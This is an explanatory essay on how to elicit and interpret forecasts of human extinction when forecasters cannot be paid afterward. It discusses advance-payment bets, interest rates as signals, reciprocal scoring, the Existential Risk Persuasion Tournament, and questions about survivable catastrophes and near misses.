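A single accepted bet shows at most that the pessimist's probability of extinction is above the break-even figure. To find out how far above, an organiser can list several offers of $100 today in exchange for different repayments in ten years, such as $110, $120 and $130, and ask her to mark every offer she would accept. He then picks one offer at random and carries it out if she has marked it. Her marks don't affect which offer he picks, so she does best by marking exactly the offers she wants.

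She should accept any repayment up to 100/((1 − q)d). If her probability of extinction, q, is 20% and her d is 0.8, her limit is about $156. She marks $150 as acceptable but not $160, so the organiser can infer that (1 − q)d lies between 0.625 and 0.667. Offering amounts in smaller steps would let him narrow that range around the true value of 0.64.

He can't learn anything more from the menu, because a forecaster who is certain of survival but has a d of 0.64 also has a limit of $156, and so does one who puts the chance of extinction at 36% and doesn't discount at all.

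More elaborate menus have the same limit. Any offer consists of some money now, x₀, and some amounts x₁, x₂ and so on at later dates that she will pay or receive only if humanity survives to those dates. Its value to her is

x₀ + (1 − q₁)d₁x₁ + (1 − q₂)d₂x₂ + …

where q₁ is her probability of extinction by the first date, and so on. Two people for whom all the products are equal will make the same choice from every possible menu. For example, someone who discounts money at 3% a year and sees a 1% yearly risk of extinction will choose almost exactly like someone who discounts at 4% and sees no risk.

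To separate q from d, the organiser needs other information. He could measure the forecaster's patience by offering her choices between payments this week and next month, when hardly anyone expects extinction, and assume that she is equally patient over decades. Or he could offer her the same menu again later. If her limit rises from $156 to $180 after some alarming news, and nothing else in her life has changed, her probability of survival has fallen by 13%. Her probability of extinction would then be 31% if it was 20% before the news, or 13% if it was zero.

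### Money that nobody can spend

An advance is worth having only if the pessimist can use it before the world ends. To be certain of paying Caplan back, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $155 in 2017, which would grow to $200 by 2030 at 2% real interest. He received only $100, so he would have had $55 less to spend. If the world ended first, he would never get to spend the $155. He would lose $55 either way, so his belief about extinction would not affect whether the bet was worth taking.

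A pessimist can avoid this by repaying with money she wouldn't otherwise have spent before the deadline, such as future wages. One suggestion is to make the repayment due a year after the deadline, so a pessimist who has spent everything has time to earn the money back. Colbourn has investments that he expects to more than double if humanity survives. If he would have held them anyway, promising part of them to Grilo costs him nothing before the deadline.

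His advance also went to PauseAI, which campaigns against the disaster he fears. He argued that €10,000 would do more good there in 2024 than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. Such a donor may accept the bet even if he puts the probability of disaster below the break-even figure, because the advance is worth more to him than its face value. The organiser then has the same problem as with a forecaster who wants to warn people, whose choices depend partly on how much influence she expects to have.

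### Why not go to a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank on better terms should do that first. A $100 loan at a fixed rate of 6% would have cost Yudkowsky $213 in 2030, while the bet will cost him $259 if inflation averages 2%.

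Access to outside loans is also a problem for the menu. Suppose a forecaster can borrow as much as she likes from a bank at 6%. Even if she is certain that humanity will survive, she should reject any offer above 6% and accept any offer below it, because she could lend the money out again or use it to pay off the bank, so her answers reveal the bank's interest rate rather than her probability of extinction.

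People can't borrow unlimited sums. When critics told Colbourn that he could borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 four years later, he replied that banks had turned him down because he had no steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, but he was paying about 10% on such a loan and the rate might rise. Grilo answered that a pessimist should borrow from banks until their terms became as bad as those of a bet, and then both borrow and bet.

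Colbourn bet mainly for publicity, to show that he took the danger seriously. Sumner thought the 2017 bet made sense for a similar reason, because it let two well-known people put their predictions on record. But publicity makes the terms harder to interpret. If the publicity from a $250 bet is worth $100 to the pessimist, her advance is in effect worth $350, and at zero interest her break-even belief falls from 50% to 30%.

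Caplan uses the comparison with loans to question whether AI pessimists take their own view seriously. He thinks that if they did, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, but he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

Even a pessimist who thinks extinction is likely may have reason to borrow only modestly. Suppose she earns $50,000 before the deadline and will earn another $50,000 after it if humanity survives. She puts extinction at 75%, isn't otherwise impatient, and has logarithmic utility, so each extra dollar matters less the more she has. Caplan offers to advance her as much as she likes if she repays double after the deadline. She should take $10,000. That leaves her $60,000 to spend before the deadline and $30,000 after it, at which point the benefit of borrowing another dollar no longer outweighs the expected harm of repaying two. A pessimist who gives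 survival a real chance has to plan for repaying the debt, so modest borrowing is only weak evidence that she thinks extinction is unlikely.

The example also shows that d includes both impatience and how badly the forecaster expects to need the money later. That need changes with the size of the bet, so her break-even belief rises from 50% on the first dollar to 75% once she has taken $10,000.

### Will the pessimist pay?

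The optimist hands over his money first and has to trust the pessimist for years. If he thinks she will pay with probability p when humanity survives, he should bet only if

(1 − q) × p × d × B > A

Grilo assumed that the money he put into his own bet would otherwise have earned 5% a year above inflation in stocks. He therefore needed at least 60% of the repayment to arrive, and he expected 90%. With those figures, the bet makes sense for an optimist who puts the probability of extinction below about 34%.

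The pessimist might default too. A dishonest forecaster who expects to repay only half the time loses nothing on average by promising to repay double at zero interest, even if she thinks extinction is impossible. Honest pessimists might also change their minds. A commenter on the 2017 bet noted that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how seriously he took the danger. Someone who expects the world to end next year has little reason to save for a debt due the year after.

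Colbourn has looked for ways to guarantee payment. He considered pledging his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him a court wouldn't enforce such a contract. Escrow ties up the money and requires a third party both sides trust. A contract that runs automatically on a blockchain would need collateral worth far more than the debt, because cryptocurrency prices can fall sharply. His preferred security was his public reputation, which he valued more than the stakes.

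Another donor used a written agreement and published the template, without promising that it would hold up in court. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive at each date. Payment in instalments gives the donor an early sign of whether Colbourn will keep his word. The condition also covers disasters short of extinction, since Colbourn would owe nothing if only half a billion people survived.

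### Betting on policies that might help

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks the advance gives neither side a sensible incentive, because the pessimist has only a short time to spend it and the optimist can't expect her to save anything. He proposes that pessimists instead bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres before 2030 or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. A pessimist who bets on a moratorium and loses was probably going to die soon anyway. If she wins, she expects to live long enough to enjoy the money.

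Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 20% chance, and thinks extinction has a 10% chance with it and a 60% chance without it. She survives with a moratorium in 18% of worlds and without one in 32%. If money matters to her only when she survives, a contract that pays $1 on a moratorium is worth 18/50, or 36 cents, to her. An optimist who also gives the moratorium a 20% chance, but sees no danger of extinction, values the contract at 20 cents. If the pessimist buys it from the optimist at 28 cents, both expect to gain, even though they agree on the chance of a moratorium.

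This gives pessimists a reason to trade. But as with the earlier contract on advanced AI, the price reflects the probability of the event given survival, so it doesn't reveal q.

Lermen's critics raised other problems. A pessimist may want money most when she can still use it to reduce the risk, but after a very effective policy there might be little left to do. She also can't spend her stake on that work while the bet runs. And every $100 she bets on a moratorium gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to block it.

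### Interest rates

A saver who buys a government bond pays now and gets her money back only if humanity survives. Ordinary lending is therefore a very large advance-payment bet on survival, with the lender as the optimist. In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to cause extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise. They noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either investors were right that AI wouldn't transform the world for decades, or markets were badly underestimating it.

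The argument rests on a standard condition for saving, which the same economists set out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People adjust their saving until a dollar they spend today is worth as much to them as a dollar they save and spend later with interest. If r is the real interest rate over the whole period, this means

(1 + r) × (1 − q) × d = 1

The interest rate is therefore a measure of (1 − q)d, the same product that an organiser gets from a menu.

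In the simplest version, the real interest rate is r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, including for extinction risk, g is the growth rate of their spending, and σ is their willingness to shift spending between dates. If σ is 1 and both ρ and g are 1%, the interest rate is 2%. Adding a yearly extinction risk of 1% would raise it to about 3%. If AI instead raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be far richer soon also have little reason to save.

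High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either disaster or extraordinary prosperity. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls the extreme cases "doom" and "bliss". A bond is equally useless to someone who is dead and to someone who already has everything she could want, so bond prices can't distinguish doom from bliss.

#### How much low rates rule out

In an interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within the historical range. He used the rate as a rough check to rule out that markets confidently expect 30% growth soon, but he accepted that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

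Moderate probabilities of extinction are also hard to detect from interest rates. A 90% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly over time, would add about 8 percentage points to the 30-year rate, an obvious increase. A 10% chance would add only about 0.35 points. A rate of 2.75% would imply a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years if the rate would have been 2% without fear of extinction, but a 7% chance if it would have been 2.5%. Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without that fear, and AI companies' heavy borrowing for data centres may already have raised it for unrelated reasons.

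#### Evidence and critics

Chow and colleagues mainly tested the link between interest rates and growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly, and found that higher rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. Critics replied that growth and interest rates have both drifted down for decades, so the many observations may amount to only a few independent ones. Good investment opportunities could also raise both at once, even if savers foresaw nothing.

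Chow and colleagues also concede that, in theory, growth might not raise interest rates if AI made people's future incomes more uncertain, if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products kept money as desirable as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. These points don't affect the extinction half of the argument, because a higher risk of death raises interest rates in all the models Chow and colleagues examine. But their evidence for that half comes from earlier studies of mortality and saving, because no data exist on how bond markets behave when people expect extinction.

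The most serious objection is that well-informed pessimists may be unable to move interest rates. In most markets, a few traders who know better can bet heavily and correct the price. A trader who foresees extinction can bet that rates will rise, but she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. If they never do, she dies with a losing or worthless position. She can also try to push rates up by spending her own savings, but even a billionaire's spending hardly affects the world's supply of capital. On this view, tens of millions of savers would have to change their plans before rates rose noticeably, so rates reflect the beliefs of savers in general more than those of the best-informed investors.

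Few investors are certain of doom, which partly answers the objection. Those who expect powerful AI but think property might still matter afterward have reasons to buy AI shares and take out cheap 30-year mortgages, and some of them do. Their borrowing pushes interest rates in the predicted direction, though only slightly while there are few such investors.

#### What happened when new models came out

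Later work looks at changes in rates, so it doesn't need to know what the rate would have been without AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had made investors expect doom or bliss sooner, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

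In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, or of about 0.05 points in expected yearly growth. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards people who save more, or it might improve the US government's finances, making its bonds safer. Howard Kung and James Paron have worked on the last possibility. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with them, also expresses doubt that lower growth expectations are the full explanation.

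The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from an earlier version of the estimates that the 2023 and 2024 releases together would have cut the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3%.

Björkegren then added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a sample of 47 models, long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. For all releases together, the effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so a general fear of advanced AI can't explain the difference. The difference is consistent with a belief that open models make disaster more likely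 and closed ones less so, but also with a belief that open models spread the gains more widely, or that companies borrow more to use them.

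## Can other people's judgements stand in for the missing outcome?

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can compare a forecaster's report with other people's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what another group will forecast. Even if the question is about 2100, the organiser can work out the prizes within days, so they don't depend on humanity surviving until then.

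Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the organiser these steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two groups that can't talk to each other.
2. Ask every forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Once everyone has answered, work out each group's median.
4. Pay each forecaster more the closer she came to the other group's median.

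If a forecaster who reports r is paid 1 − (r − m)², where m is the other group's median, she does best by reporting the average value she expects m to take. If she is sure that m will be 10%, reporting zero costs her $100 of a $10,000 prize, and she loses that money whether or not humanity survives to 2100. But her own belief, q, doesn't appear in the payment either, so it affects her report only if it affects what she expects other people to say.

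### Why everyone might agree on zero

A set of reports is an equilibrium if nobody can earn more by changing her own report while the others keep theirs. Suppose all the forecasters believe 10%, know that they agree, and expect each other to say so. Reporting 10% then earns the full prize, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But if they all expect each other to report zero, reporting zero earns the full prize, so that is an equilibrium too, and the same holds for any other number.

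Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. On an extinction question, however, zero is also easy to agree on, especially for people who know that ordinary scoring rewards it.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each answer is an equilibrium. To rule out the less careful answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and that everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can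 then win only by doing it too.

Karger and colleagues add that one such person is enough even among a million forecasters. That is true of the all-or-nothing prize in their example, but not of the median they recommend in practice. Suppose one member of each 25-person group always reports an honest 10% and the other 24 report zero. Both medians are zero, so the 24 have no reason to change. Committed honest forecasters rule out this equilibrium only if at least one group has 13 of them.

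A smaller commitment to the truth can be enough if everyone shares it. In Karger and colleagues' formal model, each forecaster cares both about being right, with weight α, and about being close to the others, with weight π. Applied to extinction, her best report is

r = (α × q + π × m) / (α + π)

Suppose every forecaster believes the probability of extinction is 10% and cares nine times as much about matching the others as about being right. A forecaster who expects the others to report zero will report 1%. But the others can reason the same way, so she should expect them to report 1% and report 1.9% herself. After ten rounds of this reasoning she reports 6.5%, and the only report at which the reasoning stops is 10%.

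This works because everybody holds the same belief. A pessimist who thinks the probability is 30% and knows that most people think it is 1% would report 3.9% with the same weights, and a larger prize would move her report closer to 1%. Karger and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess of everyone else's, which isn't true of someone who knows her view is unusual.

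They do discuss two related problems. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't would earn more by ignoring it, so they propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. Friends in different teams might also agree on their answers, so they suggest keeping the teams' membership secret.

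### Tests on COVID-19, oil prices and the weather

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They recruited 1,479 people online, dropped 195 who had rushed, failed checks or given impossible answers, and analysed the rest in three randomly assigned groups. They also recruited 17 Superforecasters. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations; lower is better.

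| Group | People | Who won the five $100 prizes | Error of best estimates | Error over the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | 423 | Those closest to what happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the Superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to what happened | −0.87 | −0.82 |

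Reciprocal scoring produced best estimates about as accurate as those from outcome scoring, and clearly more accurate than the control group's. The last column also includes estimates of how high or low each number might go, and on that measure outcome scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage.

The experiment shows that predicting experts' forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But the Superforecasters in the panel were competing to predict events accurately, which tied their forecasts to what happened. (The instructions told the reciprocal group that the panel's scores would depend on matching other Superforecasters, so participants may not have known that the panel was competing on accuracy.) A panel's forecasts of extinction can't be tied to the outcome in the same way. Also, none of the ten questions asked for the probability of a rare event,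 so the results don't show whether reciprocal scoring can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on a set of questions, most of which no outcome could settle. In summer 2020, they asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, and paid them for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

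The teams also forecast deaths without any new policy, and Karger and colleagues could check those forecasts. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the median forecaster saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The United States had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Predicting 2021 deaths a year ahead was hard under any payment scheme, but the result shows that forecasters can agree on which policies work best and still be far too optimistic about total deaths.

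Nineteen of the forecasters later answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. One reason forecasters gave for this was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things people can check. They propose pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

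### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, applied the method to extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 Superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but a table in the same post gives forecasts from 88 Superforecasters. A later post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 Superforecasters and 80 experts, which is consistent with the table.

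The tournament had four stages, in which participants made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both through discussion with a team. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers paid for several things:

- **Forecasts up to 2030.** The organisers could compare these with what happened, for example on whether a small pandemic occurred.
- **Forecasts beyond 2030.** Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the Superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions.
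- **Arguments.** Participants could win prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament's estimates for 2100 are medians of the participants' *own* forecasts. According to Hadshar, a participant's reciprocal score depended on her predictions of other people's forecasts, so she had nothing to gain by stating a low probability of extinction herself, much as if she had been paid a flat fee for that forecast.

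"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

(The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists.)

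Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who commented on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* partly blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

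Better discussion might not have helped much. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a later project with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group initially put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had barely moved closer together. This is a problem for reciprocal scoring, because the argument for a single honest equilibrium depends on careful people expecting each other to reach the same answer.

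The medians also depend on who took part. According to commenters on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the Superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the Superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community where many people worry about existential risk.

### Who reported exactly zero?

Very few participants forecast an extinction probability of exactly zero, the answer that survival-only scoring would reward. Grilo (2024) counted these forecasts for 2100 in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

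| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Exact zeros | Zeros from Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 (3.2%) | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 (4.3%) | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 (6.2%) | 8 |
| Natural causes except disease | 159 | 9 (5.7%) | 6 |

Superforecasters made up about half of the participants but gave most of the zeros. They may have brought a habit from platforms that score forecasts against outcomes, or have thought extinction very unlikely. Grilo supposes that the zeros stood for astronomically small probabilities. Some participants entered such numbers. His yearly figures imply that the middle 90% of the non-zero forecasts for any cause ranged from about 0.001% to 49%.

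The results are evidence that forecasters can give low probabilities without a survival incentive. The median Superforecaster said 1%, the same as the median on Metaculus, even though Superforecasters wouldn't earn anything in 2100 from a low number. Superforecasters and experts were also paid under the same rules, so the incentive can't easily explain the sixfold difference between their medians.

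Astral Codex Ten points out that reputation also gave the forecasters little reason to misstate their estimates. If humanity survives to 2100, nobody will think that settles whether 0.4% or 3% was the right estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. By Bayes' rule, survival would favour the lower figure by only 1.03 to 1.

The forecasts of extinction by 2030 may be an exception, since the organisers used reciprocal scoring only for later dates. But the Superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.01%, and under the quadratic rule with a $10,000 prize, someone who believes 0.01% gains only a hundredth of a cent by reporting zero.

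The tournament still wasn't a controlled test of the incentive. It had no comparison group that the organisers would pay only in 2100, and its forecasters were different people from those on Metaculus. Its results suggest that sincere scepticism can produce a median of 1%, but some people on Metaculus may lower their forecasts to gain points.

#### Scores for predicting other people

Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of Superforecasters on this measure put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all Superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people.

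If skill at predicting people correlates with skill at predicting the distant future, these lower figures deserve more weight. But Hadshar also points out that Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other Superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may just know each other's opinions.

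### Percentages or odds?

The format of the question may affect answers more than the payment does. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for a percentage.

An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts had already thought their views through and Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that even a thousandfold effect would completely change the picture. As far as the published discussion shows, the institute had tested the effect only on the public.

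Karger conceded in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. The 2022 report had proposed letting forecasters practise on events with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where such events can happen often enough to learn from.

### Did the more accurate forecasters see less risk?

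By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute analysed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

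Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median Superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

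Participants who were good at predicting other participants had given lower estimates of extinction, but short-run accuracy at predicting events had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. This weakens the case for giving extra weight to people with high reciprocal scores.

The lack of correlation is informative because the questions should, if anything, have favoured people who expect little to change. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and a simple rule predicting no change did at least as well as the typical participant. But 38 questions covering about three years are a small sample and can't show whether either group is right about 2100.

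### Asking the survivors

Some questions on Manifold also replace the outcome with a judgement, but a later one. They ask what probability of extinction people will eventually say was right. A panel in 2100 may well decide that the risk was 10%, so traders no longer have an automatic reason to predict zero.

But the panel will know that humanity survived, which should lower its estimate of the risk. One of these questions, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century*, proposes a correction based on the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two positive numbers, α and β. α works like a count of past survivals and β like a count of past extinctions, so the average probability of extinction is β/(α + β).

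If s is humanity's chance of survival, the distribution gives each value of s a weight proportional to

s^(α − 1) × (1 − s)^(β − 1)

When humanity survives, Bayes' rule multiplies this by s, which adds one to α. Under the proposal, experts in 2100 will state an α and a β for humanity's survival since the start of 2024. One question will resolve to their median β, and a companion question will resolve to their median α minus one, to reverse the update.

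Suppose the right distribution in 2024 has α = 9 and β = 1, so the risk is 10%. Survivors should raise α to 10, which lowers the risk to 1/11, or 9.1%. Subtracting one from α restores the 10%. The correction is larger when the panel has less other evidence. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, survival lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, but with α = 900 and β = 100, the risk barely changes.

Taking the two medians separately can distort the result. Suppose three experts state (100, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 11) for α and β. After the subtraction, the first expert's numbers imply a risk of 1% and the other two experts' imply 10%. But the median α is 100 and the median β is 1, so the questions would resolve to a risk of 1%. The organiser could avoid this by correcting each expert's numbers first and then taking the median risk.

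Hindsight bias is harder to remove. People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. If the experts in the first example state an α of 30 instead of 10, subtracting one from it gives a risk of 3.3%. A trader who foresees this should predict 3.3%, even if she believes the risk is 10%.

#### What survivors will and won't have seen

People may also have survived because the danger never arose. In the earlier example about advanced AI by 2040, 45% of the surviving worlds have no advanced AI. People there would have little evidence about how dangerous it would have been, and might decide that the risk had been 1%. If people in the worlds with advanced AI correctly judged that it had carried a 20% risk, the average judgement across all surviving worlds would be 11.4%, not far below the forecaster's belief of 12.4%. But if they took their survival as a sign that AI had been fairly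 safe and put the risk at 2%, the average would be about 1.5%.

Even unbiased and well-informed panels would mislead on average, because panels are more common in safe worlds. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the century's technologies carry a 1% risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that they carry a 50% risk. Her overall probability of extinction is 10.8%. By 2100, any survivors will have learned which risk they faced. Among surviving worlds, 88.8% faced the low risk and 11.2% the high one, so the panels' average estimate is only 6.5%. Subtracting one from α hardly changes this, because a panel that knows the risk precisely will state a very large α.

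An organiser could correct for this by asking forecasters to predict 1/s instead, where s is the panel's figure for the chance of survival. The average of 1/s among surviving worlds is

0.888/0.99 + 0.112/0.5 = 1.121

and 1/1.121 is 89.2%, exactly the chance of survival that the forecaster believed. The method works because a world with a survival chance of s is under-represented among survivors by that factor, and 1/s restores its weight.

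This approach fails if some worlds have no chance of survival. Suppose the dangerous technologies were certain to kill everyone, so that the forecaster's probability of extinction is 20.8%. Only the safe worlds would then have a panel, every panel would correctly report a risk of 1%, and the organiser would conclude that the forecaster believed 1%.

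## Can the question be changed so that someone is left to settle it?

An organiser can also ask about an event people would survive, such as a smaller catastrophe, a near miss or an early warning sign. Someone is then left to settle the question and pay the forecasters. But to turn their answers into a probability of extinction, the organiser has to assume how often such an event leads to extinction, and survivors can check very little of that assumption.

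### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked Metaculus users how likely the population is to shrink by a tenth or more within five years. Companion questions in the site's Ragnarök series cover the next step, the chance that such a catastrophe kills at least 95% of people. Carried through to extinction, the split is

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

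The equation is exact, because humanity can't die out without shrinking by at least a tenth.

Most catastrophes of this size would leave billions of people alive, so an organiser can score forecasts of the first factor. He can't do the same for the second, because if humanity died out, nobody could record a yes. He cancels the second question if no catastrophe happens, and the answer is no if one happens and humanity survives. Forecasters therefore score best by reporting zero for the second factor, which makes the product zero as well.

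Even the first factor comes out too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of causing extinction. She expects no catastrophe in 90% of worlds, a survivable one in 8% and extinction in 2%. She can collect only in the first two cases, so her best report is the probability of a catastrophe given survival, which is 8/98, or about 8.2%. The table shows how her best report changes with the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction, with the chance of a catastrophe held at 10%.

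| Chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction | Best report for the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The forecasters who most fear extinction therefore have the most reason to understate the first factor. The calculation assumes that a fatal catastrophe leaves no time to pay forecasters. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity one year and everyone else three years later, the organiser could pay them in between. But a survivable catastrophe might bankrupt him. If he could pay after only half of the survivable catastrophes, the forecaster's best report would drop from 8.2% to 4.3%.

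Splitting the question can make shading more profitable. With the quadratic rule and a separate $10,000 prize for each question, honestly reporting 20% for the second factor costs the forecaster $32 on average, compared with $4 for honestly reporting 2% on a direct extinction question. The organiser does better if he scores the first factor and pays a flat fee for the second. If she is honest when she has nothing to gain by lying, he gets 8.2% for the first factor and 20% for the second, which multiply to 1.6%, close to her true 2%.

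Metaculus forecasts of the first step were fairly steady, between 30% and 35% from October 2024 to October 2025. Forecasts of the next step for AI, the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, have moved much more. They fell from 68% around October 2024 to 45% that December. By August 2025 the forecast was 22%, according to the page for Tamay's question, and in June 2026 it was 30%. If everything else stayed the same, the drop from 68% to 22% would cut the implied chance of near-extinction from AI by about two-thirds, although no disaster had tested either figure.

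The second step is less likely for other causes. Metaculus puts its probability at 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 7% for a biological one. Someone who agreed with these figures would have little reason to understate the probability of the catastrophe itself.

A 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people, so extinction would require a further step. Tamay's summary of the series put the chance of "near or complete annihilation" this century at 3.7%, which combines two very different outcomes. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) covers the last step, and at one point showed a median of 29% and a range of 8% to 50% among 44 forecasters. Multiplying the 3.7% by the ends of that range gives a 0.3% to 1.9% chance of extinction.

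The split still helps show where forecasters disagree. In the 2022 extinction tournament, AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the Superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe was almost six times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the probability of a catastrophe, which survivors could score.

### Near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong proposes betting on even smaller events, namely near misses. His examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, and the rate of nuclear or biotech accidents. These events happen repeatedly, so traders lose money if they expect too few or too many.

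The incentive to shade a forecast almost disappears when the question is about near misses, because they rarely lead to extinction. If a forecaster gives a conventional war between nuclear powers a 30% chance and thinks 5% of such wars would end in extinction, she scores best by reporting 28.9%.

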